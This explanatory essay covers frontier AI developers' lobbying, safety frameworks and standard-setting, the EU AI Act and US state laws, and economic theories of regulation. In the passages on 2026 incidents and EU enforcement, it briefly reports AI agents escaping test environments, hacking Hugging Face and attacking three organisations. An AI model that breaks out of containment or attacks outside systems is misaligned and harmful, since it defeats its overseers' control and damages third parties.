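# Why frontier AI developers lobby, regulate themselves and help write the rules

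## The companies at the frontier and the rules that bind them

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. Most lists have the same five companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to the rocket company SpaceX and goes by SpaceXAI. Their models answer questions, write software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Laws for these models are recent and still incomplete, and the companies have helped shape them. They lobby legislators, publish safety rules for themselves and help draft the technical detail of official rules.

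### Why there are so few

Training a frontier model takes a very large stock of specialised chips, and serving it to customers takes more. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used chips with the combined computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 processors. By the same measure, Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins of error. Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders have to guess how Google splits its chips between the lab and everything else.

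Frontier AI developers' costs are large and growing fast. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, including $4.1 billion on training models and roughly $2.7 billion on running them for customers. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent about as much on compute and infrastructure alone as its total expenses for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute and infrastructure spending for all of 2023 was $433 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is triple the 2025 amount according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

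The leading AI developers are few and very well funded, but capability is less concentrated than computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from companies like these, and the five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) in October 2026 came from the Chinese company Z.ai and scored where the closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

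AI experts are also scarce. When Meta set out to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted to hire and offered them enormous pay packages. Governments can't match that pay. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study of how regulators keep up with technology, describes a severe shortage of US federal staff with AI expertise, which it attributes partly to uncompetitive pay. The European Commission has a similar shortage. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

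Hiring would only partly narrow that gap, because much of what a regulator needs to know exists only inside the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of outside experts, points out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. The problem is worse for models that a company uses only in-house. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators have no independent way to find out that such a model exists or what it can do.

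Developers know more about their models than regulators do, but they aren't fully informed either, as events in 2026 showed. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology, said in November that the companies had filed incident reports but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

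### Lobbying, self-regulation and standard-setting

Lobbying is the attempt to persuade legislators or officials to adopt, change or drop a binding rule. A binding rule is a legal duty that a court or public authority can enforce with a penalty or an order. Lobbying can be for a law as well as against it. In May 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wrote to ask for a veto of Connecticut's broad new AI law, arguing that it risked a fragmented set of rules across the states. The governor signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

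Self-regulation covers rules that companies set for themselves, alone or together, without being legally required to. Frontier developers mainly do this through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will apply in response. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number a year earlier, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Self-regulation also includes voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that are not in themselves legally enforceable.

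Standard-setting means writing the tests, thresholds and procedures used to judge compliance with a rule or promise. For example, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells out how a developer can show that it meets the much vaguer duties in the AI Act. Developers commented on drafts of the code before deciding whether to sign it. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it.

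In practice, lobbying, self-regulation and helping to write the rules overlap. On the day in May 2026 when the Illinois House passed a safety bill that OpenAI had endorsed, the company released a Frontier Governance Framework designed to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The framework is voluntary, but most of its commitments are, or soon will be, legally required in at least one of those states.

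### What binds them in December 2026

Frontier developers face many rules, which cover parts of their business and take effect on different dates. Only some are in force so far.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Binding in December 2026? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Yes; penalties possible since August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office |
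| European Union | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | No; signing helps to show compliance with the Act | No one directly; the AI Office enforces the Act itself |
| California | SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | State Attorney General |
| New York | RAISE Act | Not until 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Not until 1 January 2027, and most duties a year later | State Attorney General |
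| United States, federal | Comprehensive AI statute | None exists | No one |
| United States, federal | Testing agreements with CAISI | No | No one |
| United States, federal and state | General law: consumer protection, civil rights, liability, competition | Yes | Federal agencies, state authorities and courts |

The EU's AI Act is the most far-reaching of these rules. Any provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, must document certain information for authorities and for businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These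 duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information and access to a model, order safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act's separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI have been postponed to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

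The Office has so far used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August, as described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and in November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their escaped agents. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, but the Commission would confirm only the requests.

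It isn't settled whether the Act covers the incidents. Some lawyers say it applies only to models already on the market, and these models were in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Office won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model gets out and affects the EU market. No court has yet ruled on that reading.

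The three American state laws all cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold for the most advanced models is ten times lower, at 10^25, so it covers more models. Only a handful of models exceed the American threshold today, though Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A large developer must publish a safety framework, issue a transparency report when it releases a model, and report serious incidents to the state. It must also send the state regular summaries of its own assessments of "catastrophic risk" from models it uses internally. New York's statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over $1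 billion in property damage. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that the incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with making a biological weapon.

The state laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report incidents and how their compliance is checked. California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* predicts that this gap will complicate compliance. Illinois also allows 72 hours, cut to 24 if someone's life is in imminent danger, and it is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The audits, framework duties and incident-reporting duties don't start until January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. A duty to file disclosure statements and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk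 take effect in Illinois in January 2027.

These laws are lighter than a list of their duties suggests, for two reasons. First, the developer writes its own safety framework, so an Illinois auditor will check a company against a document the company drafted. The law prescribes the topics but largely lets the developer decide how much risk is too much. Second, the fines are small for firms of this size. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $3 million buys about forty minutes of compute. Bad publicity or a lost government contract would presumably hurt more than a fine.

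Frontier developers are subject to the same general laws as everyone else. The Federal Trade Commission already uses consumer protection law against unfounded claims about AI products, and federal civil rights law covers discriminatory outcomes from AI systems, according to the National Law Review. Competition law limits agreements between rivals, which could include a joint promise to delay a product. Competition law and related laws also apply to the developers' parent companies. In 2026 the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, its law on the conduct of the largest online platforms.

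People harmed by an AI system can sue under liability law, but they have to prove how the system behaved, so the right to sue is less useful when the defendant holds the evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) identifies seven things that developers have and claimants usually lack, including access to the model, the logs of its use, the expertise to know what to ask for and the computing power to run tests.

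The largest gap is in federal law. Congress has passed narrow laws, such as one in 2025 against AI-generated intimate images, but no comprehensive AI statute. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that state and industry representatives were still arguing on 1 December about whether such a statute should override state laws. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The closest thing to a federal safety law is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that one of its two sponsors is rewriting so that stricter state laws would survive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for national security risks, but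 only when developers agree.

Frontier AI companies support some new rules and oppose others. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported the Illinois law and sent representatives to the signing, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to its audit requirement. xAI accepted the safety chapter of the EU's code but challenged Colorado's AI law in court, a suit that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions. Colorado's legislature rewrote the law before the suit was resolved. What determines when a developer supports a rule and when it resists one?

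## What institutional theories predict when rules are weak

Economists and legal scholars have several explanations for why companies lobby, regulate themselves and help write rules, and they developed most of them by studying railways, oil refiners and chemical plants. A company may want to bend regulation to its own benefit, fill gaps that officials can't, head off something stricter, burden its competitors, or obtain a rule that it thinks necessary but can't afford to follow alone. It may have several of these motives at once. Any of them could lead a company to call publicly for regulation, so each explanation needs an observation that would count against it.

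### Capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. In his account, industries give political parties votes and resources in return for the use of the state's power to coerce. An industry can seek cash subsidies, control over who may enter its market, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing.

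Cash subsidies attract new firms that take a share of the money. A limit on entry keeps the gains with the firms already in the market, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek one. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed any new trunk airline to enter the market by the time he wrote.

Voters allow this because they rarely notice. By Stigler's figures, oil import quotas cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, and he thought an informed public vote would have rejected them. But no such vote takes place, and the cost to each person is too small to be worth investigating. The refiners have a strong reason to follow the issue and pay for a campaign.

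The refiners still have a free-rider problem, because each benefits from the quota whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why small groups cope with this better than large ones: each member's share of the gain is larger, and the others notice when someone doesn't contribute. According to ProMarket, an economics publication based at the University of Chicago, Stigler concluded from Olson that compact groups of producers would out-organise consumers. He was more cautious about differences between industries, calling it a plausible conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. If he was right, five frontier developers should be unusually good at lobbying together.

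Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railway stations, which competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one. Across the states, limits were looser where more farms had trucks, where roads were better, and where longer rail hauls meant that trucks and trains competed less.

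Other explanations fit the same numbers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that states with long rail hauls may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They also note that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas within about fifteen years of Stigler's article, and adopted consumer and environmental rules that industry had opposed. Both developments are hard to reconcile with a theory in which industries acquire regulation to keep competitors out.

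Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much higher standard of proof, under which it isn't enough that a rule happens to suit a company. They define capture as an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public's interests and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should say what the public interest required, in terms that others can challenge, and show that policy moved away from this and towards the industry, and that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of the shift.

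The public interest is hard to measure in AI policy. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests measuring it by the statutes that Congress has passed, so that capture means a departure from a statute's purpose. That would work for the EU's code of practice, which one can compare with the AI Act. But Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, so a claim that developers captured US federal AI policy needs another standard, such as an earlier draft of the same bill, and people will disagree about whether the earlier draft was better.

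Observers can see regulatory capture where there is little evidence of it. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars later blamed the influence of existing broadcasters, who gained from having fewer competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in the volume's *Conclusion*, report that there is essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, supported the refusal. They also describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty in which honest regulators of a complex industry adopt rules that favour it because they need its specialised information. The public may even do better under those rules than under a ban or no regulation. The EU's small AI Office would presumably rely on developers for information whether or not they had captured it.

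Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation. Carpenter and Moss think the more plausible cases of capture in recent decades are those in which industries weaken regulation, which they call corrosive capture. One of their examples comes from the 1990s and early 2000s, when US banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to federally chartered banks and thrifts.

An industry may also want a weak regulator to survive. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Scholars have quoted this letter as proof of capture ever since. Carpenter and Moss object that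 it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

A captured rule can still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when the regulation does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without it. They suspect that strong capture is rare. If developers softened a safety law, that is a reason to strengthen it, and only sometimes a reason to repeal it.

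Where rules are weak, capture theory predicts that an industry will try to keep them mild for its own members or add barriers against newcomers. A favourable change that no company had worked for would count against the theory, as would a strict law passed despite the developers' united opposition. Stigler accepted this kind of test. In a passage that Carpenter and Moss quote, he wrote that his theory would fail if a group with more at stake and lower costs of political action lost to a group with less at stake and higher costs.

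### Incomplete law and missing institutions

Companies can also end up writing rules because legislators can't write complete ones. Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete Law*, call a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every potentially harmful action. They argue that no general law can do this, because it must cover many people for a long time and nobody can foresee every case that will arise. Rapid technological change makes the gaps larger. Someone must therefore have the power to interpret the law, adapt it and extend it to new cases, which they call residual lawmaking power.

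For example, it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing, and whoever settles that question will be making law as well as applying it.

Pistor and Xu compare three possible holders of this power. Legislatures make rules before harm occurs. Courts fill gaps afterwards, and only when someone brings a case, because a court that started its own cases would lose its neutrality. Regulators can write rules in advance and also investigate or stop conduct on their own initiative. Pistor and Xu conclude that regulators do better than courts when the law is highly incomplete, the potential harm to others is large, and the dangerous actions can be standardised well enough to write rules about them. Otherwise they prefer courts. Their history of financial markets fits the argument, since England, Germany and the United States all set up regulators after courts had failed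 to enforce highly incomplete law.

Frontier AI clearly meets the first two conditions, if one accepts that catastrophic harm is possible. Standardisation is harder because experts still disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous, and the companies hold much of the knowledge needed to settle this.

Pistor and Xu discuss only public lawmakers, assume that all of them try to serve social welfare, and set capture aside as a secondary problem. Their theory explains why someone has to fill in the law, but not why companies should. *Allocating Law-Making Powers* addresses this by treating self-regulation as a transfer of residual power to producers. In its model, self-regulation becomes relatively more efficient with increases in populism, political polarisation and uncertainty about how institutions will carry out a policy. All three conditions describe American AI policy fairly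 well.

Markets can have gaps like those in law. In a 1997 article on emerging economies, Tarun Khanna and Krishna Palepu of Harvard Business School argued that companies there often face "institutional voids", meaning they lack supporting institutions such as reliable courts, financial analysts and business schools. Large business groups such as India's Tata fill some of these voids themselves, for instance by training their own managers. This helps the economy, but it also gives the groups an advantage over outsiders who can't do the same. AI has few established auditors or certifiers, so developers test their own models and write their own definitions of dangerous capability.

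Jade Leung, then a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that AI companies were better placed than governments to lead in the early stages. Governments move slowly, lack technical staff and have power only within their borders, she said, while companies see the technology develop in real time and already operate globally. Her examples included companies that make DNA to order, which began screening their customers voluntarily. The government adopted screening as policy a couple of years after most US firms were doing it. She added that companies can't pass laws, and that outsiders are often better at checking compliance.

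Expertise doesn't settle who should decide, however. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but that when they leave the job to industry, unelected people make choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster innovation. Clark works at Anthropic, so this is partly an insider's criticism of leaving the rules to companies like his own. He and Hadfield propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them.

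If incomplete law is the main reason developers write rules, their own rules should be most detailed where the law is vaguest and officials know least. Their role should also shrink as public bodies gain the staff and access to take over, and a company that stepped in only because nobody else could would have no reason to object. Lobbying to keep a regulator short of staff or information would therefore count against this explanation, as would drafting technical detail that defeated the plain purpose of the statute.

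### Forestalling

Companies may also regulate themselves to keep others from regulating them. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a contest between polluting firms and consumers who would like a law against the pollution. Consumers will organise and campaign for the law only if it would benefit them by more than the campaign costs. Firms can reduce that benefit by voluntarily cleaning up part of the pollution.

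In simplified notation, let *v* be the amount of voluntary clean-up, *G(v)* what consumers would still gain from a law, and *C* their cost of organising. *G* falls as *v* rises. Consumers stay out of politics when *G(v)* ≤ *C*, so the firms choose the smallest *v* that keeps consumers out, provided this clean-up costs the firms less than the law would.

Firms deter the public from entering politics much as an established company deters a new competitor. The company normally does this by making entry less profitable, for example by building a factory large enough to win a price war. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms instead deter the public by making it better off, though it may gain less than it would have from a law. If organising a campaign becomes harder, *C* rises and the firms can deter the public with a smaller *v*.

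To test the idea, Maxwell and colleagues looked at releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation and found that firms cut their releases as membership grew. This is good evidence that companies respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they respond to the threat of regulation in particular, because a large conservation group can organise a boycott as well as lobby for a law. Voluntary cuts can also help firms avoid future liability, deter boycotts, attract fewer inspections and encourage stricter standards that hurt competitors (Innes and Sam, 2008).

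An invented example shows when firms save money by forestalling a mandate. Five identical firms face a possible mandate that would cost each of them 100. Its probability is 0.5, so each firm's expected cost is 50. The firms could adopt a voluntary programme that costs each of them 15. Each firm that adopts it lowers the probability of the mandate by 0.06, so the probability falls to 0.2 if all five do.

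| Firms that adopt | Probability of mandate | Expected cost to a firm that adopts | Expected cost to a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – | 50 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 59 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 53 | 38 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 47 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 41 | 26 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 35 | – |

If all the firms adopt the programme, each one's expected cost falls from 50 to 35. But each firm pays 15 to adopt it, and its own adoption saves it only 6. Whatever the others do, a firm is therefore 9 better off staying out, and it still benefits from their programme. If every firm reasons this way, none adopts the programme and each one's expected cost stays at 50.

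Five firms have a fair chance of escaping this trap. They can meet, watch each other and make clear that the programme ends if anyone leaves. A firm that believes this is choosing between 35 and 50, so it stays in. Not all five have to join, because three adopters are already better off (47 each) than with no programme, although the two who stay out do better still.

Suppose instead that there are fifty firms, and the probability again falls to 0.2 only if all adopt. Each firm's programme then lowers the probability by 0.006, which is worth 0.6 to that firm. At least 26 firms would have to join before the members gained on balance, and nobody would believe a threat to abandon the whole programme because one firm defected. So a concentrated industry is more likely to produce joint commitments, though competition law may limit what its firms can agree to.

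The firms may stand to lose different amounts. If the mandate would cost one of the five 300, its programme alone would save it 18 at a cost of 15, so it would go ahead without the others. This suggests that the company with the most to lose from a law will often be the first to make promises.

A weak threat changes the result. If the probability of a mandate is only 0.1, each firm's expected cost is 10, so a programme costing 15 isn't worthwhile even if it removes the threat altogether. If the programme cut the probability by the same proportion as before, to 0.04, it would save each firm 6. The firms might agree on something that costs less than 6, such as a public statement of principles. Forestalling theory therefore predicts cheap promises when legislation is unlikely, and costly ones only when a law is a real prospect and the promises could still stop it.

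Governments sometimes want voluntary programmes for their own reasons. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) studies agreements in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to firms that reach environmental goals. In Lyon's model, these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has ruled out a tax, rather than an inexpensive way to avoid inefficient regulation, as earlier work treated them. A voluntary commitment can thus mean that officials had a strong threat and gave it up in exchange for the commitment, or that they had no threat and accepted what firms would offer. To tell which, we need to know how likely a law was at the time and how much the commitment cost the firms.

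Further complications make forestalling hard to detect. A voluntary step may simply pay for itself. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* raises this possibility for companies that cut waste and pollution together, and an AI developer that protects its models from theft is also protecting its investment. A lack of voluntary action is hard to interpret too, because a firm with low compliance costs may hold back to avoid showing officials that it could bear strict enforcement (Maxwell, *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*). Lyon and Maxwell (2012), in *Self-Regulation, Negotiated Agreements and Social Welfare*, find that when several kinds of voluntary agreement are available at once, the outcome depends critically on who moves when and who has more bargaining power.

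The most useful evidence of whether developers regulate themselves to forestall legislation is timing. If they do, they should make commitments when a law looks likely, cite them as a reason not to legislate, and let them weaken once a law looks unlikely. Keeping an expensive commitment after that point, or asking legislators to make it binding, would count against this explanation.

### Raising rivals' costs

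A company that asks for a binding rule may be looking for a competitive advantage. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if the change raises its competitors' costs sufficiently more. The competitors then have to charge higher prices or sell less, and the firm gains some of their sales.

Fixed costs are the simplest way for a rule to do this. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year for a team, an audit and legal work, regardless of a company's size. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for one with $100 million, which could put the smaller company out of business.

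A revenue threshold removes this effect. With a threshold of $500 million, as in the American state laws, the $100 million company pays nothing while its large competitor still pays $20 million, so the rule slightly favours the smaller company. The burden no longer falls on start-ups, but some of it moves to companies that grow past the threshold, since $20 million is about 4% of revenue for a company just above it.

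A threshold has little effect on rivalry between the largest developers. $20 million would be insignificant to any of them, so a rule could hurt one more than another only if it affected how they do business. A company that already pays for outside audits would gain if a competitor had to start paying for them too. A ban on releasing models for anyone to download could destroy an open developer's strategy without hurting a closed developer.

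Small firms often win exemptions for political reasons. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%, according to Stigler. He thought this was typical of industries with many firms, because small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for start-ups is evidence against the theory that large companies support rules to raise their rivals' costs, but it doesn't prove that the large companies were being generous, because they may have opposed the exemption and lost.

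The economist Bruce Yandle described the alliances behind many such rules in 1983. In his example, Baptists support laws that close liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because the closures remove their legal competition. The Baptists supply the moral case, which the bootleggers couldn't make for themselves, and the two groups don't have to cooperate.

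The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance over regulation, applies this theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns, but argues that the result is the same because compliance costs fall mostly on smaller firms. It adds that large developers might want protection because the technological lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten others close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* similarly argues that the largest companies call for regulation partly because they hope to raise their competitors' costs.

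These arguments are about motive, which older research shows is hard to infer from a rule's effects. The economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that US workplace-safety and environmental rules hurt small firms and firms in southern states more than others, and concluded that larger firms were using regulation as a weapon. Carpenter and Moss object that this correlation can't show why the rules were adopted, because nearly every rule costs some companies more than others. Once large firms had paid to comply with limits on cotton dust in American factories, they stopped asking for changes, which the economist Kip Viscusi attributed to the barrier the limits created for newcomers. Carpenter and Moss say inertia or broad public support could also have kept the limits in place.

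The bootleggers' profit also doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong. Sunday drinking may be harmful no matter who gains from the ban, just as an AI model may be dangerous no matter who gains from regulating it.

If this explanation is right, developers should favour rules with high fixed costs and low thresholds, and requirements that they already meet and their competitors don't. The explanation fits badly when a developer supports exempting smaller companies, or endorses a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors.

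### Sincere concern under competition

A company's managers can also be Baptists. They may think that the technology is dangerous and still build it quickly, because if they slowed down alone, they would lose customers without stopping anyone else. Such a company would want a rule that also bound its competitors.

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the same problem in a 1973 paper on ice-hockey players. A player without a helmet sees slightly better and looks tougher, so each goes without, even though all of them might prefer a rule that made everyone wear one. A player can go without a helmet and still favor the rule without being hypocritical or confused, because the rule would make him safer and he would give up no advantage if his opponents wore helmets too.

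*Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* examines how far companies will regulate themselves for moral reasons when no law requires it. Its model assumes that people have reciprocal altruistic preferences, meaning they are willing to do their part if others do theirs. Free riders therefore limit voluntary restraint. Labels and certification help up to a point, and organisations that enforce commitments help more. In the model, for-profit enforcers are more aggressive than non-profit ones. Pressure from campaign groups also widens self-regulation. This implies that a concerned company should welcome enforcement, because enforcement makes its own restraint practical.

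Concentration also helps, because when five companies build most of the leading models, a rule for those five covers most of the problem. But the rule has to reach all the serious competitors. An American law may not bind a developer in China, and a Californian law may not bind a company that does no business in California. A sincere developer could therefore oppose a local law and ask for a national or international one, but so could an insincere developer that expects the wider law never to pass.

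No one can observe sincerity directly, so this explanation is hard to test. It can account for a company keeping a burdensome promise, but also for the company dropping that promise because a competitor didn't follow. A better test is how the company responds when a binding rule has been proposed. A concerned company should support a version with real enforcement and duties that go beyond what it already does, even if smaller competitors are exempt and no stricter bill is likely. The forestalling and raising-rivals'-costs explanations both predict that a company would oppose such a rule or at least stay quiet.

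Even that support might come from concern for reputation. Leung noted that Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all responded to backlash from employees and the public over their uses of AI, because losing staff or customers affects profits. She also argued that companies driven only by profit still need stable societies and functioning markets, so even they have a reason to avoid a catastrophe. Which rules a developer will support depends on whether its fear of a disaster is strong enough to outweigh this year's sales, and may not depend much on whether that fear is moral or commercial.

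The clearest evidence against a company's sincerity is that it calls for regulation in general but opposes a bill that would make its own promise enforceable. The company may reply that the bill is badly drafted, which is sometimes true, and its proposed amendments help to check this. Clearer definitions or a longer deadline would fix the drafting, while deleting the penalties would remove the assurance that competitors will comply.

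### What to look for in the cases

Suppose a developer endorses a law requiring audits of companies with over $500 million in revenue. It could be acting out of sincere concern. It could also be capture, if the developer had first persuaded legislators to weaken the audit, or forestalling, if a stricter bill was about to pass. The threshold makes it unlikely that the developer was trying to burden start-ups, but it may have wanted to burden a large competitor that had never paid for an audit. If legislators let the industry define an adequate audit because they couldn't do so themselves, incomplete law is also part of the explanation.

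The endorsement alone isn't enough to choose between these explanations. It is more informative to look at earlier drafts of the bill, the company's private lobbying, the prospects of stricter legislation and the company's conduct afterwards.

| Explanation | What developers should do when rules are weak | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Work to keep rules on themselves mild, or to add barriers against newcomers, and succeed at the public's expense | Strict rules pass despite the developers' united opposition, or a favourable change occurs without any action by them |
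| Incomplete law and institutional voids | Write rules where the law is vague and officials lack expertise, then hand over as public bodies become able to do the job | Developers oppose giving regulators staff, access or information, or write detail that defeats the law's purpose |
| Forestalling | Make commitments when a law is likely, cite them as a reason not to legislate, and weaken them when the threat fades | A company keeps costly commitments after the threat has gone, or asks for a law to enforce them |
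| Raising rivals' costs | Support rules with high fixed costs and low thresholds, or requirements that they already meet and competitors don't | A company supports exemptions for smaller competitors, or a rule that costs it more than its rivals |
| Sincere concern under competition | Ask for enforceable rules that bind all serious competitors, including duties beyond their current practice | A company opposes an enforceable version of its own promises, or seeks to remove the penalties |

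## Two White House pledges: 2023 and 2026

Forestalling theory predicts that companies will make more demanding promises when a law is close than when it isn't. Two joint safety pledges by leading AI companies make a comparison possible. Joe Biden announced the first in July 2023 and said that government action would follow. Donald Trump announced the second in September 2026 and ruled out restrictions on the day the companies signed.

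### The commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight commitments they made. The companies would test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and share what they learned about risks with each other, governments and researchers. They would guard the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns in training, which are most of what a thief needs to run a copy) and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would develop watermarks or other ways to tell users that AI had made a picture or recording, publish what their systems could and couldn't do, study harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI to help with problems like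 cancer and climate change.

The pledge had no penalties and no way to check compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained at the time in *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading A.I. Companies* that voluntary commitments were not enough for companies this large. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it covered none of the products the companies were already selling. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

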